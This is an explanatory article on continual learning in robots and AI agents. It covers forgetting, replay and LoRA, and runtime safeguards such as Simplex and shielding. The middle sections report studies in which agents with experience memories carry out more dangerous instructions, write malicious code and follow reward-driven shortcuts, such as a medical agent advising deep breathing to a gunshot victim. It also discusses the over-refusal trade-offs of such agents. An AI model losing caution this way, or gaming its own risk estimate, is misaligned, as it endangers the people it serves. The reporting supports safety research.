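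Hardness is 1 for a cup and 0 for a towel. With both weights at 2, the robot grips a cup with the correct force of 4, but grips a towel with a force of 2 when it needs 6. Training on towels raises *w*₁ to 6 but doesn't change *w*₂, which has no effect when hardness is 0. The robot now grips towels correctly but grips cups with a force of 8, twice what they need. Weights of 6 and −2 would have worked for both objects, but training on towels alone could not have produced them.

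For a large network, a common approximation of the damage is

rise in old-task error ≈ ½ (*f*₁Δ₁² + *f*₂Δ₂² + …)

where each Δ is the distance a weight moved and each *f* measures how sensitive the old behavior is to that weight. An update does little harm if it mostly moves weights to which the old skills are insensitive. Large networks seem to have many of these. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, measured how sensitive old skills were in the direction that a new task pushed the weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.02 for a VLA with seven billion weights and 0.16 for a network with 12 million.

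Keeping a robot's behavior fixed would prevent forgetting, but also learning. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old skills (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple safeguard against forgetting can severely impair learning. While a robot arm learned each new task from demonstrations, the safeguard also trained it to imitate its previous version on the same examples. For "open the top drawer," the demonstration shows the arm pulling the drawer open, but the previous version, which never learned to open drawers, supplies a different movement for the same picture and instruction. The safeguard cut the arm's success on newly learned tasks from 62% to 20%, and from 85% to 9% in one set of simulated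 tasks.

### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer (NBT). For each task, researchers take the robot's success rate just after it learns the task and subtract its success rate on the same task after it learns each later one. They average these differences for each task, then average across tasks. The last task counts as zero because nothing follows it. The success rates in this example are invented.

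| After learning | Cups | Towels | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 90% | | |
| Towels | 70% | 80% | |
| Drawers | 50% | 60% | 85% |

Success with cups dropped by 20 points and then by 40, an average of 30. Success with towels dropped by 20. NBT is therefore (30 + 20 + 0) / 3, or about 17 points, which papers usually write as 0.17. A negative value means old skills improved while the robot learned new ones.

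NBT can give a good score to a robot that learns poorly. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* that a fall from 90% to zero counts as 0.90 and a fall from 40% to zero as 0.40, although the robot has lost the whole skill in both cases. They suggest dividing each drop by the initial success rate. A robot that never learned a task also has nothing to forget, so NBT should be reported with the success rate on new tasks. In the simulated test where Zhao and colleagues saw success on new tasks fall to 9%, the safeguard had the best NBT of the methods they compared.

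### Remedies and their costs

Experience replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. In the two-weight network, adding a cup example to the towel training would bring *w*₂ down to −2. Replay requires extra training and storage, and in a home the stored examples would be camera recordings of somebody's kitchen. *PHASER* (2026) reports that ordinary replay also picks too few examples of brief but critical steps. Closing the gripper on a kettle handle takes a moment, while carrying the kettle across the room fills most of the recording, so a random sample can miss the grasp.

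Zhao and colleagues make a small replay store more effective by pairing new pictures with old instructions. While the robot learns to fold towels, the training program might show the previous version of the model the towel scene with the instruction "bring the cup," and train the new version to give the same response. This doesn't conflict with the towel demonstrations, because they come with a different instruction. On the real arm, this raised success on new tasks from 62% with replay alone to 78%, and final success across all five tasks from 78% to 86%.

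Another remedy is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. The most common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA might train one table of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, then add their product to the original, which means adjusting 16,000 numbers instead of a million. If each task has its own addition, later tasks can't overwrite it, and Hu and colleagues measured no forgetting with separate additions. But learning one task then didn't help the robot learn the next, and the number of additions grows with the number of tasks.

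Training on demonstrations can push the network toward a movement it would almost never have made, which may require large changes. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself and training makes its more successful attempts more likely, so its behavior shifts gradually from what it already does. Hu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a large pretrained VLA and LoRA, without replay, and then removed one component at a time. They tested this on a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a bowl.

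| Version | Final success | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81% | 0.003 |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 30% | 0.787 |
| Ordinary training of all weights instead of LoRA | 7% | 0.409 |
| Small network instead of a large VLA | 13% | 0.114 |

The small network's NBT looks mild only because the network learned so little. Its success rate had been about 67% before this training began.

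It is less clear how far reinforcement learning protects old skills in general. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depended on how far training moved a model's behavior from the original, and that reinforcement learning moved it less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between the size of the shift and the amount of forgetting was only 0.52. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, not robots, on recent problems involving medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The models forgot severely even with reinforcement learning.

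Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests used material the models may have seen before. They also explain that a common safeguard fails because it limits how much a model's behavior changes on examples of the new task, whereas forgetting is a change in behavior on the old ones. Their concern about familiar material may apply to robots too, since the VLA in the bowl experiment succeeded 57% of the time before its training began. Practice also takes many attempts. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000, all in simulation.

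Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, a November paper on simulated drones that follow spoken-style instructions, use a loss term to hold behavior steady where nothing needs fixing. When the drone fails, the simulator returns it to a point shortly before the failure, and the drone tries several other actions. It continues the flight after each one, and the program keeps an action as a repair only if the drone gets past the danger twice. Training then minimizes

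loss = 0.8 × error on repairs + 0.2 × departure from current behavior on sound stretches of flight

The second term resembles the safeguard that stopped the robot arm from learning, but it applies only to situations where the drone's current behavior already works, so it doesn't compete with the repairs.

Over three rounds, the drone's success rate rose from 46% to 67%, and collisions fell from 39% of test flights to 19%. The retention term contributed a small part of this improvement. Without it, success after the first round was the same, but the drone collided on 32.0% of flights instead of 29.5%. It had begun to turn more often everywhere because many of the repairs were turns. From the second round on, Wu and colleagues also replayed earlier repairs, but this made almost no difference. Most of the old repairs still worked for later versions of the drone.

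Users would still have to get used to changes in the drone's behavior. Its typical peak altitude rose from 10 to 36 meters, because many repairs took it over obstacles. On training routes where both the original drone and the first updated version failed, their failures were typically 40 meters apart, compared with 13 meters for two flights by the same version. Someone who had learned where the original drone tended to fail would often have been watching the wrong place. The method also relies on returning to the moment before a crash, which is possible only in a simulator.

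### The 2026 findings on large robot models

In March, Liu and colleagues published the most encouraging result. They used LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm learns suites of ten household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. They trained two pretrained VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on one task after another from demonstrations, and compared them with three much smaller networks that had little or no pretraining. All five models used replay. The table shows average NBT for three of the suites.

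| Stored samples per task | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about 20%) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| 100 (about 2%) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| 10 (about 0.2%) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

The VLAs forgot almost nothing with 1,000 samples per task, but with ten they forgot about as much as the small networks. The fourth suite, LIBERO-10, has the most varied scenes and is probably the most like a home. GR00T's NBT on that suite was 0.06 with 1,000 samples but 0.53 with 100. Without any replay, the VLAs' NBT was between 0.56 and 0.76 on the two suites tested, so their "surprising resistance" depended on replay.

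Much of the lost skill was recoverable. When Liu and colleagues retrained Pi0 on a task it seemed to have forgotten, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time. A small network usually took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time. A household could benefit from Pi0's quick recovery only if someone noticed the loss and the old demonstrations still existed.

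In May, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* whether simulated results like these were too optimistic. They argued that simulated tasks resemble one another too closely, that the models may have encountered the benchmark during pretraining, and that researchers had set the scale for the robot's movements using data from all the tasks, including those it had yet to learn. A robot in use can't know the range of movements future tasks will need.

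Zhu and colleagues therefore recorded 4,000 demonstrations on real robot arms. Five tasks needed one arm, such as hanging up a cup, and five needed two, such as folding a T-shirt. They trained π0.5 on the tasks in each set one after another, keeping the movement scale from the first task. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points in the one-arm set and 69 in the two-arm set. With replay, they rose by about 2 points in both sets, and the final average was 97.

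Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real-world data than simulated benchmarks had suggested. But the March experiments also found severe forgetting without replay, so the two studies agree more than that conclusion implies. The real-world experiments also showed that replay needs careful tuning. When old examples made up only 5% of the training batches, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points. At 50%, old skills improved but the robot learned new tasks less well. When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, the replay settings that had worked before no longer protected the two-arm skills, and the researchers had to replay two-arm examples more often.

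In November, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated the March experiment with Pi0 and 1,000 stored samples per task. It then tested the same tasks in altered scenes, changing the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, instruction wording or the robot's starting position, or adding noise to its sensors. The last column of the table estimates the NBT that total forgetting would produce. This is nine-tenths of the success rate in altered scenes when the robot first learned the tasks, because the last of the ten tasks always contributes zero to the NBT.

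| Task suite | NBT, familiar scenes | Initial success, altered scenes | NBT, altered scenes | NBT if it forgot everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Object | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Goal | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In familiar scenes, Pi0 again forgot almost nothing. In altered scenes, it lost most of its ability on the first two suites and practically all of it on the others, often after learning one or two more tasks. The loss on LIBERO-10 appears smallest, at 0.16, only because the robot had little ability there to begin with.

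These findings are compatible because replay protects the cases it rehearses. The stored examples and the tests that showed almost no forgetting both came from the original scenes. The two-weight network shows how a robot can lose skill on cases that fall between the rehearsed ones. Training with both towels and cups gives weights of 6 and −2, which are right for both objects. But before the training, the robot would have gripped a rubber cup of hardness 0.5 with a force of 3, and it now uses 5. If 3 was right, the robot has lost an ability, and tests with towels and ordinary cups would not reveal the loss.

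Ruiz and colleagues found signs that Pi0 had not lost the information it needed. In altered scenes, its internal signals still mostly indicated where the object was, but a simple decoder fitted to familiar scenes could no longer read them correctly. They tested one model in simulation with a single training run, so the exact losses might differ in other setups. Their experiment also leaves open whether reinforcement learning would preserve skills better in altered scenes. Hu and colleagues give some reason for hope, since their robot generally got better at tasks it had never practiced. However, they did not retest its old tasks in altered scenes after each update.

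### Passing the old tests

On the Object suite, Pi0 succeeded about nine times in ten in familiar scenes, both when it learned the tasks and after later training. In altered scenes, the NBT of 0.48 implies that its success fell from 64% to roughly 10%. A company that repeated only its original tests would have missed this drop and calculated a compatibility score close to 1, which is weak evidence of how the robot performs in other scenes.

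A person who relies on such a robot may be the first to discover the loss, because homes change more than test scenes do. Of the seven kinds of change, moving the robot's starting position hurt performance most on average, even before any forgetting. Suppose the woman's family moves the charging dock to the other side of the kitchen. The robot might have coped with this in its first month, and she may remember that it did. After several updates, it still carries the kettle perfectly from the old spot, so her trust seems well founded until the robot starts from the new spot and fails.

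## Can harmless experience make an agent less safe?

In several experiments, agents with an experience memory refused requests less often than the same agents without one, even when every lesson in the memory came from a harmless task. This happened even though learning through a memory leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the agent keeps its old skills and whatever training taught it to refuse dangerous requests.

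### Harmless chores, then dangerous requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied forgetting) tested seven language models in a simulated home, with the models' weights fixed. Acting as the agent, each model planned how a household robot should carry out instructions. The agent first did 269 harmless chores, and the software condensed that experience into short lessons stored in its memory. The agent then received 269 dangerous instructions, such as turning on a candle and putting it in a cabinet. For each one, the software added three relevant lessons to the prompt.

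The table shows how many of the dangerous instructions three of the models carried out.

| Model | Without memories | With memories | Extra dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% | 21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 39.0% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 36.4% | 32 |

The other four models, all from the Qwen3 family, got worse by 3 to 9 percentage points. Agents also got worse on two sets of web tasks after learning from harmless browsing. On one set, the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%. All 21 results were increases, though some were small, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

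A household would have trouble noticing that its robot had become less cautious. Each successful chore adds a lesson to the robot's memory and gives its owner another reason to trust it. She sees it get better at making tea, but she can discover the loss of caution only if someone gives it a dangerous instruction. She might do that by accident, for instance by asking it to put away a candle she has forgotten is lit.

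The results may not carry over to her kitchen, because the home was simulated and many of the instructions were crude, such as opening a cabinet and breaking a window. GPT-4o graded all the results, including its own, although Zhao and colleagues report that its grades closely matched those of human graders. Even without memories, the models carried out between 16% and 30% of the dangerous household instructions, so the memories made an existing weakness worse.

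### What the lessons leave out

Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that lessons from successful chores teach an agent how to act but never when to refrain. For the candle task, the software retrieved three lessons: identify and activate key components, locate objects and put them where they should go, and break a task into smaller steps. These lessons were correct, but none mentioned fire. The model labeled all three as relevant, then planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet.

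To check this explanation, three annotators looked at cases where the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o in the simulated home, they attributed 53% of these cases to lessons about actions that are dangerous in the wrong setting, such as lighting something, and another 21% to general procedures such as "open, then place."

In the remaining 26% of cases (39% for Claude), the lessons had mainly helped the model write its plan in a usable format. The model may never have been cautious in these cases, and without the lessons it may have just failed to write a workable plan. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. The danger to people nearby is the same, but restoring the model's old caution would not help where it had none.

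A long prompt can make a language model behave worse whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed the lessons and padded the instructions to the same average length. The table shows how much each prompt change raised or lowered the share of dangerous instructions that a model carried out, in percentage points.

| Model | Lessons added | Padding added instead |
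|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6.7 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.8 | 0 |

The increases with lessons differ from those in the earlier table because here the memory grew as the agent worked, instead of staying fixed. With padding, the models behaved about as they had without memories. The researchers also traced how strongly each part of the prompt influenced one model's output. The padding lost most of its influence in the network's deepest layers, while the lessons kept theirs.

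This is good evidence that length is not the cause, but weaker evidence about what in the lessons makes the model less safe. The padding in the paper's example also told the model to work toward the goal step by step, so a general push to act doesn't seem to be enough. But the example prompts with lessons asked the model to discuss whether to use each one before planning. This may have led it to work out how to do the task before considering whether to do it. Testing lessons of equal length on an unrelated subject, introduced in the same way, would help separate these explanations.

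*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a related study of 13 models by much of the same team, found that agents consistently depend on raw records of past attempts but often disregard or misread condensed lessons. If so, it is a little odd that condensed lessons change their conduct so much. Perhaps a lesson can affect an agent that doesn't follow it closely, and three reminders of past successes make another attempt more likely whatever they say.

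In the simulated home, a Qwen3 model consistently carried out dangerous instructions more often when it retrieved seven or nine lessons per task than when it retrieved one or three. As the memory grew over time, unsafe behavior rose early and then mostly leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps on web tasks, one model's rate of unsafe behavior rose from about 52% to just over 55%. A robot that does ten jobs a day would finish 800 in less than three months, so the effect of several years of lessons is unknown.

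### Remembering refusals

One possible remedy is to give the agent memories of refusing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a memory that keeps only successes can leave out the refusals, failures and corrections that show when a lesson applies. It also says that adding them is not yet an established defense.

In tests with four models, Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks in with the harmless ones and controlled which outcomes the agent remembered. If it remembered carrying out the harmful tasks, it became even less safe. If it remembered refusing them, unsafe behavior rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse some of them. In the simulated home, a mixture of both kinds of memory gave results in between.

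Harmless experience could make an agent less safe if the agent retrieves memories by their similarity to the current task, because similar tasks can differ in how dangerous they are. For example, a robot that once refused to pour water over an alarm clock might retrieve that refusal when someone asks it to pour water into a kettle.

How much over-refusal matters depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that memories of refusals cut the share of these the robot carries out from 30% to 20%, and that they make it refuse 5% of harmless requests. Over 10,000 requests, the memories would prevent one dangerous act and cause about 500 needless refusals. That might be worthwhile if the dangerous act would have started a fire. But a family that faces 500 needless refusals may well switch the robot off, or get used to insisting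 until it complies.

An agent may be able to learn to refuse dangerous requests without refusing so many harmless ones. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a chat system that stores defensive rules but applies them only when a classifier flags a request as an attack. After the system collected rules against four families of attack, it refused 9.6% of a set of harmless requests, some of them worded to sound dangerous, such as "kill a process." A household robot would need an equally good way to tell when to refuse. That is probably harder, because "put the candle away" is dangerous only if the candle is lit, which the robot can't tell from the words alone.

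### Other ways an agent can lose its caution

A self-evolving agent can change more than its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". They tested software agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow, then tried some simple remedies.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a remedy |
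|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools | Unsafe handling of a later task | Not measured | 65.5% | Not tested |

The model row comes from a network that trained itself on coding problems it had invented. The problems contained nothing harmful, yet all four networks of this kind became less safe. In one of them, safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with reinforcement learning, and to 52.3% when the researchers trained it to imitate its own correct solutions. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning tends to disturb old skills less than imitation does. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered most of the loss in the one network where the researchers tried it, but it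 needed outside data and human supervision, which a robot learning alone would not have.

The memory result is the most striking, and the closest to what Zhao and colleagues found. After a large coding model drew lessons from 50 ordinary software problems, its success rate on such problems rose from 46% to 60%, but its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell by 45 percentage points. The share of those requests it fully carried out rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor fully complied. Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently did not reduce performance on the software problems, but it restored only slightly more than a quarter of the lost refusals.

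A workflow is the sequence of steps an agent follows to produce an answer. An automatic optimizer, rewarded only for correct code, replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a step that picked one of them. The extra attempts alone may explain most of the drop in refusals that followed. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The agent may have been as cautious as before on each attempt but had three chances to comply. Asking the selection step to avoid unsafe answers helped only a little. A robot that drew up several plans and chose the most complete one could have the same problem.

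Shao and colleagues had eight models write small programs as tools for one task, then gave them a similar task where security mattered. The models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers built the tasks around known security flaws and had no earlier rate to compare with this one, so the result shows that the problem arises easily but not how common it is. They suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this. In a separate test, a warning about tools from the internet raised the rate at which one model refused to adopt malicious ones from 7% to 69%.

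Experience can also do harm when people reward the wrong thing. In another of their experiments, the agents' memories included high ratings for certain shortcuts. A medical agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with such memories, compared with 0% without them. Reminding the agents to use the memories only as a reference cut the rate to 51.4%. A language model graded the responses, but human graders disagreed with it on no more than two of the 40 cases for each model.

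Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand, so they are not harmless experience like the kitchen chores. But the researchers also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By the sixtieth conversation, its conduct had collapsed. A care robot could deteriorate in the same way if the woman thanked it warmly for letting her skip a bitter tablet.

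### Newer tests and defenses

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be more likely to keep refusing, but this varies a lot. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often a model that first refuses a dangerous request carries it out later in a long task. The rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The benchmark puts models under continued pressure and does not test the effect of lessons from past tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* included trials on a real two-armed robot but did not compare agents with and without memories.

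*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline outside the home. The agents started with empty memories and worked through harmless problems in math, science, coding and tool use, learning only whether each answer was right. As they gained experience, they generally got better at the problems but did worse on tests of qualities such as safety, privacy and truthfulness, though the pattern varied by subject.

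An August study seems at first to disagree. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of computer agents and methods for saving skills. After a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, 15 of the combinations did harm during a new session that contained only harmless requests. When the agents had learned from harmless tasks alone, harm in that session averaged just 1.5%, compared with 13.1% after the mixture. (In a separate test of two combinations, it was 16% without any malicious tasks, so 1.5% may be too reassuring.)

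The difference probably arises because Mao's team gave the agents harmless requests afterwards, while Zhao's team gave them dangerous ones. Harmless experience may seldom lead an agent to do harm unprompted, but it may still make the agent more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

Mao and colleagues also built a defense, SafeEvolve. Whenever the agent writes a skill, one component scores its risk and marks the unsafe parts, and another deletes or narrows those parts without adding anything. Later, the system favors useful, low-risk skills and retires any that it repeatedly links to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. The table shows results in the new session after the agent had encountered malicious tasks.

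| Defense | Harmful outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same system, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Compared with no defense, SafeEvolve-UP removes three-quarters of the harm and lowers usefulness by only 1.3 points. Its advantage is less clear against the version that ignored safety, which removed most of the harm just by weeding out skills that weren't useful. That version's completion rate on harmless tasks was also 20 points higher than SafeEvolve-UP's. Each row covers 150 tasks, so the gap between 8.0% and 5.3% is 12 harmful outcomes against 8, which could easily be chance.

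SafeEvolve would also do little to make the robot with the candle safer, because it checks for unsafe procedures and the three lessons in that case contained none. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that correcting memories protected nine models better than safety instructions in the prompt did, but the memories it tested were contaminated to begin with, so it is also limited as evidence about harmless experience.

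Cheng and colleagues propose something closer to what the candle case needs. Their system attaches a note to each lesson about the risks of reusing it, and it draws lessons from failures as well as successes. It also keeps a usefulness score for each lesson, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every use:

new score = old score + α × *c* × (*r* − old score)

Here *r* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, *c* is the lesson's estimated contribution to the result, and α sets how fast the score changes. If α is 0.5 and a new lesson was wholly responsible for a success, its score rises to 0.75. The formula doesn't account for safety, so a lesson about lighting candles would climb the ranking each time it worked, and safety would depend on the model following the attached note. Cheng and colleagues report that the system reduces the decline in trustworthiness. A specific warning may well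 work better than the general reminder that Shao and colleagues tried, but both leave the decision to an agent whose judgment the memories have already influenced.

*EMBGuard* (2026) moves that decision to a separate model. The guard receives a camera image and the robot's proposed action, judges whether the action would be dangerous, and explains the hazard. It could still miss that the candle is lit, but it doesn't read the robot's memories, so a year of successful chores would not make it more likely to approve a dangerous action.

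## How can a robot learn within limits that do not change?

Besides adding a separate guard, engineers can set other limits that a robot's learning cannot change. Before the robot enters a home, they can fix which of its parts may change, which movements it may make and how much it may experiment. The robot is then free to learn within those limits.

### Putting a ceiling on risk

Feng and colleagues write the idea as a formula. Leaving out hardware, the agent looks for the change to itself that gives the highest value of

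expected performance − λ × cost of the change

while meeting two conditions:

predicted risk ≤ ε

cost of the change ≤ β

Expected performance covers a set period after the change. The weight λ sets how much each unit of cost counts against performance, ε is the highest acceptable risk, and β is the budget for change. Feng and colleagues don't specify what counts as a cost. Computing time is an obvious candidate, but in a household the cost could also include how much new behavior the woman has to get used to.

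The figures in this example are invented. With λ at 0.5, a risk ceiling of 1% and a budget of 10, the agent would retrain its grip module.

| Change | Expected performance | Cost | Performance − 0.5 × cost | Risk of a spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.1% |
| Add a note about wet handles | 82 | 1 | 81.5 | 0.1% |
| Retrain the grip module | 90 | 5 | 87.5 | 0.8% |
| Retrain the whole network | 97 | 20 | 87 | 3% |

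The winning change makes a spill eight times as likely as before, but the formula does not penalize that increase because it counts risk only above the ceiling. The budget applies to one update at a time, so ten updates that each use 5 would all pass, though together they use five times the budget. Engineers could prevent this by also limiting the total change since the last version that people tested.

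Risk is the hardest term to estimate. Serious failures are rare, so by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 tries without a serious failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The agent also has to judge a version of itself that has never run. In the formula, risk also depends on the surroundings after the update, including where the woman will be standing.

Searching for the best change makes the problem worse, because the agent tends to pick changes whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose it considers 20 ways of carrying the kettle, each of which would spill the water 2% of the time. It tries each one 50 times in simulation and accepts any that never spills. Each method has a 36% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is over 99.9%.

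The risk estimate also has to come from something the agent can't alter. Otherwise, an update could meet the ceiling just by lowering the estimate, without reducing the risk.

### Limiting what may change

Engineers can make risk easier to judge by allowing only certain kinds of change.

| What may change | What the robot can gain | What can go wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and written skills | Better plans, fewer repeated mistakes | Misleading lessons, less caution | Edit or delete the entry |
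| A small added module | Finer movements for particular tasks | Bad corrections in unfamiliar situations | Detach the module |
| The whole policy | New movements and abilities | Loss of any old skill | Restore a saved copy and lose everything learned since |
| Goals | Useful work that nobody assigned | Success by the wrong standard | Restore the old goal, then find the changes that served the new one |

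*Self-Evolving Embodied Agents via Skill-Harness Evolution* (2026) tests SHAPER, a system that learns through written skills. In its manipulation tests, one network plans and a VLA carries out the plan, and neither changes. SHAPER rewrites the planner's written advice and a short program that chooses which past images and actions the planner sees. After a few practice tasks, the planner reviews what went wrong and proposes revisions, and SHAPER keeps the versions that do best on a separate set of tasks. Automatic checks reject any program that opens files, imports other code or runs too long.

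After practice on 15 tasks, the success rate on 800 new simulated tasks rose from 28.25% to 34.5%. In one task, where the robot had to fetch a book, the original planner kept repeating the same command after the book was partly off the shelf, until time ran out. The revised advice was to check for progress and change the command if there was none, and the robot got the book. On a second benchmark, where the agent explores a scene to answer questions about it, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 49.8%. Each round of learning cost less than $3 in model use. Accuracy fell in two of the ten question categories, but by only one question each.

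Retraining the VLA on the same 15 tasks raised its success rate from 23.25% to just 24%, and lowered it from 45% to 38% on one of the four task groups. This is weak evidence against retraining in general, because 15 examples are very few for a large network. SHAPER also has not yet run on a real robot.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, did use a real robot. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who trained the drones.) Their system adds a small network to a VLA whose weights stay fixed. The small network compares the current scene with a similar moment from an earlier attempt and works out a correction:

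movement = VLA's movement + correction

The researchers trained the small network in advance and then fixed its weights too. Once the robot is in use, only its memory grows, because the robot stores each successful attempt. The researchers compared this method with other ways of learning on four tasks, including placing bottles and putting things in a drawer.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
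| VLA alone | 25.8% |
| Copying movements from memory | 18.2% |
| Corrections without memory | 31.2% |
| Retraining the whole policy with retrieved examples | 39.5% |
| Retraining the whole policy during use | 26.2% |
| Dejavu, up to 300 stored steps per task | 50.8% |
| Dejavu, up to 1,000 stored steps per task | 70.2% |

Memory helped only when combined with a module that could adapt old movements to the new scene. The gain was smaller in simulation, where Dejavu raised one VLA's success rate from 76.5% to 87% and a stronger VLA's from 95.2% to 97.2%. All the methods had the same amount of practice, so retraining might catch up if given more.

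Dejavu's rules for choosing memories could lead a robot to spill a kettle. The robot stores attempts that reached the goal and gives priority to the shorter ones, so it would favor the fastest carry that happened not to spill. Training penalizes large corrections, but tilting a full kettle by a few degrees is enough to spill it. Keeping the weights fixed also doesn't ensure that the robot stays cautious, as the experiments with harmless chores showed.

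Goals are the riskiest thing to let a robot change, because it uses them to judge all its other changes. If the robot decides that its job is to finish the chores before noon, it may store hurried attempts as successes and train its grip module on them. Restoring the old goal would leave those memories and that module in place.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers also need to limit the robot's actions, whichever parts of it may change. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified one when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset maneuver that rolls the plane and pulls up.

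The decision module can also return control once the danger has passed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies this to mobile robots and notes that the backup may perform worse than the controller it replaces. In the kitchen, the backup might slow the robot and lower the kettle onto the nearest clear surface, because freezing in place could be dangerous if the kettle was already tilting.

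Simplex suits a learning robot because Simplex doesn't require anyone to verify the learned part. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the aim is to limit the learning controller's authority to conditions where the safety argument still holds. The robot could retrain its whole policy without invalidating the proof that the backup works.

The proof has to cover everything the new policy might do. With gentle braking of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 12.5 cm to stop, but at 1 m/s it needs 50 cm. If engineers set the switch to trigger 30 cm from a person because the robot had never moved faster than 0.5 m/s, and an update then doubled its speed, the switch would trigger too late to prevent a collision.

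Sometimes engineers can't verify the backup either, for example because it is another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks while the system runs. They proved that this prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The backup should also differ in design from the main controller. *GURU* points to experience in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault that every identical copy shares. A robot whose policy and backup rely on the same vision network could lose both if that network failed.

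Shielding blocks individual actions instead of switching controllers. Engineers describe the world as a limited number of states, mark the forbidden ones, and work backward to find the actions that make a forbidden state unavoidable. Suppose the kitchen floor is a row of squares. The robot moves 0, 1 or 2 squares each second, and its speed can change by at most 1 from each second to the next. If it is one square from the woman and moving at speed 2, it can slow only to 1, so it will hit her. So when the robot is three squares away and moving at speed 2, the shield stops it from keeping that speed for another second, because that would leave it one square away at speed 2.

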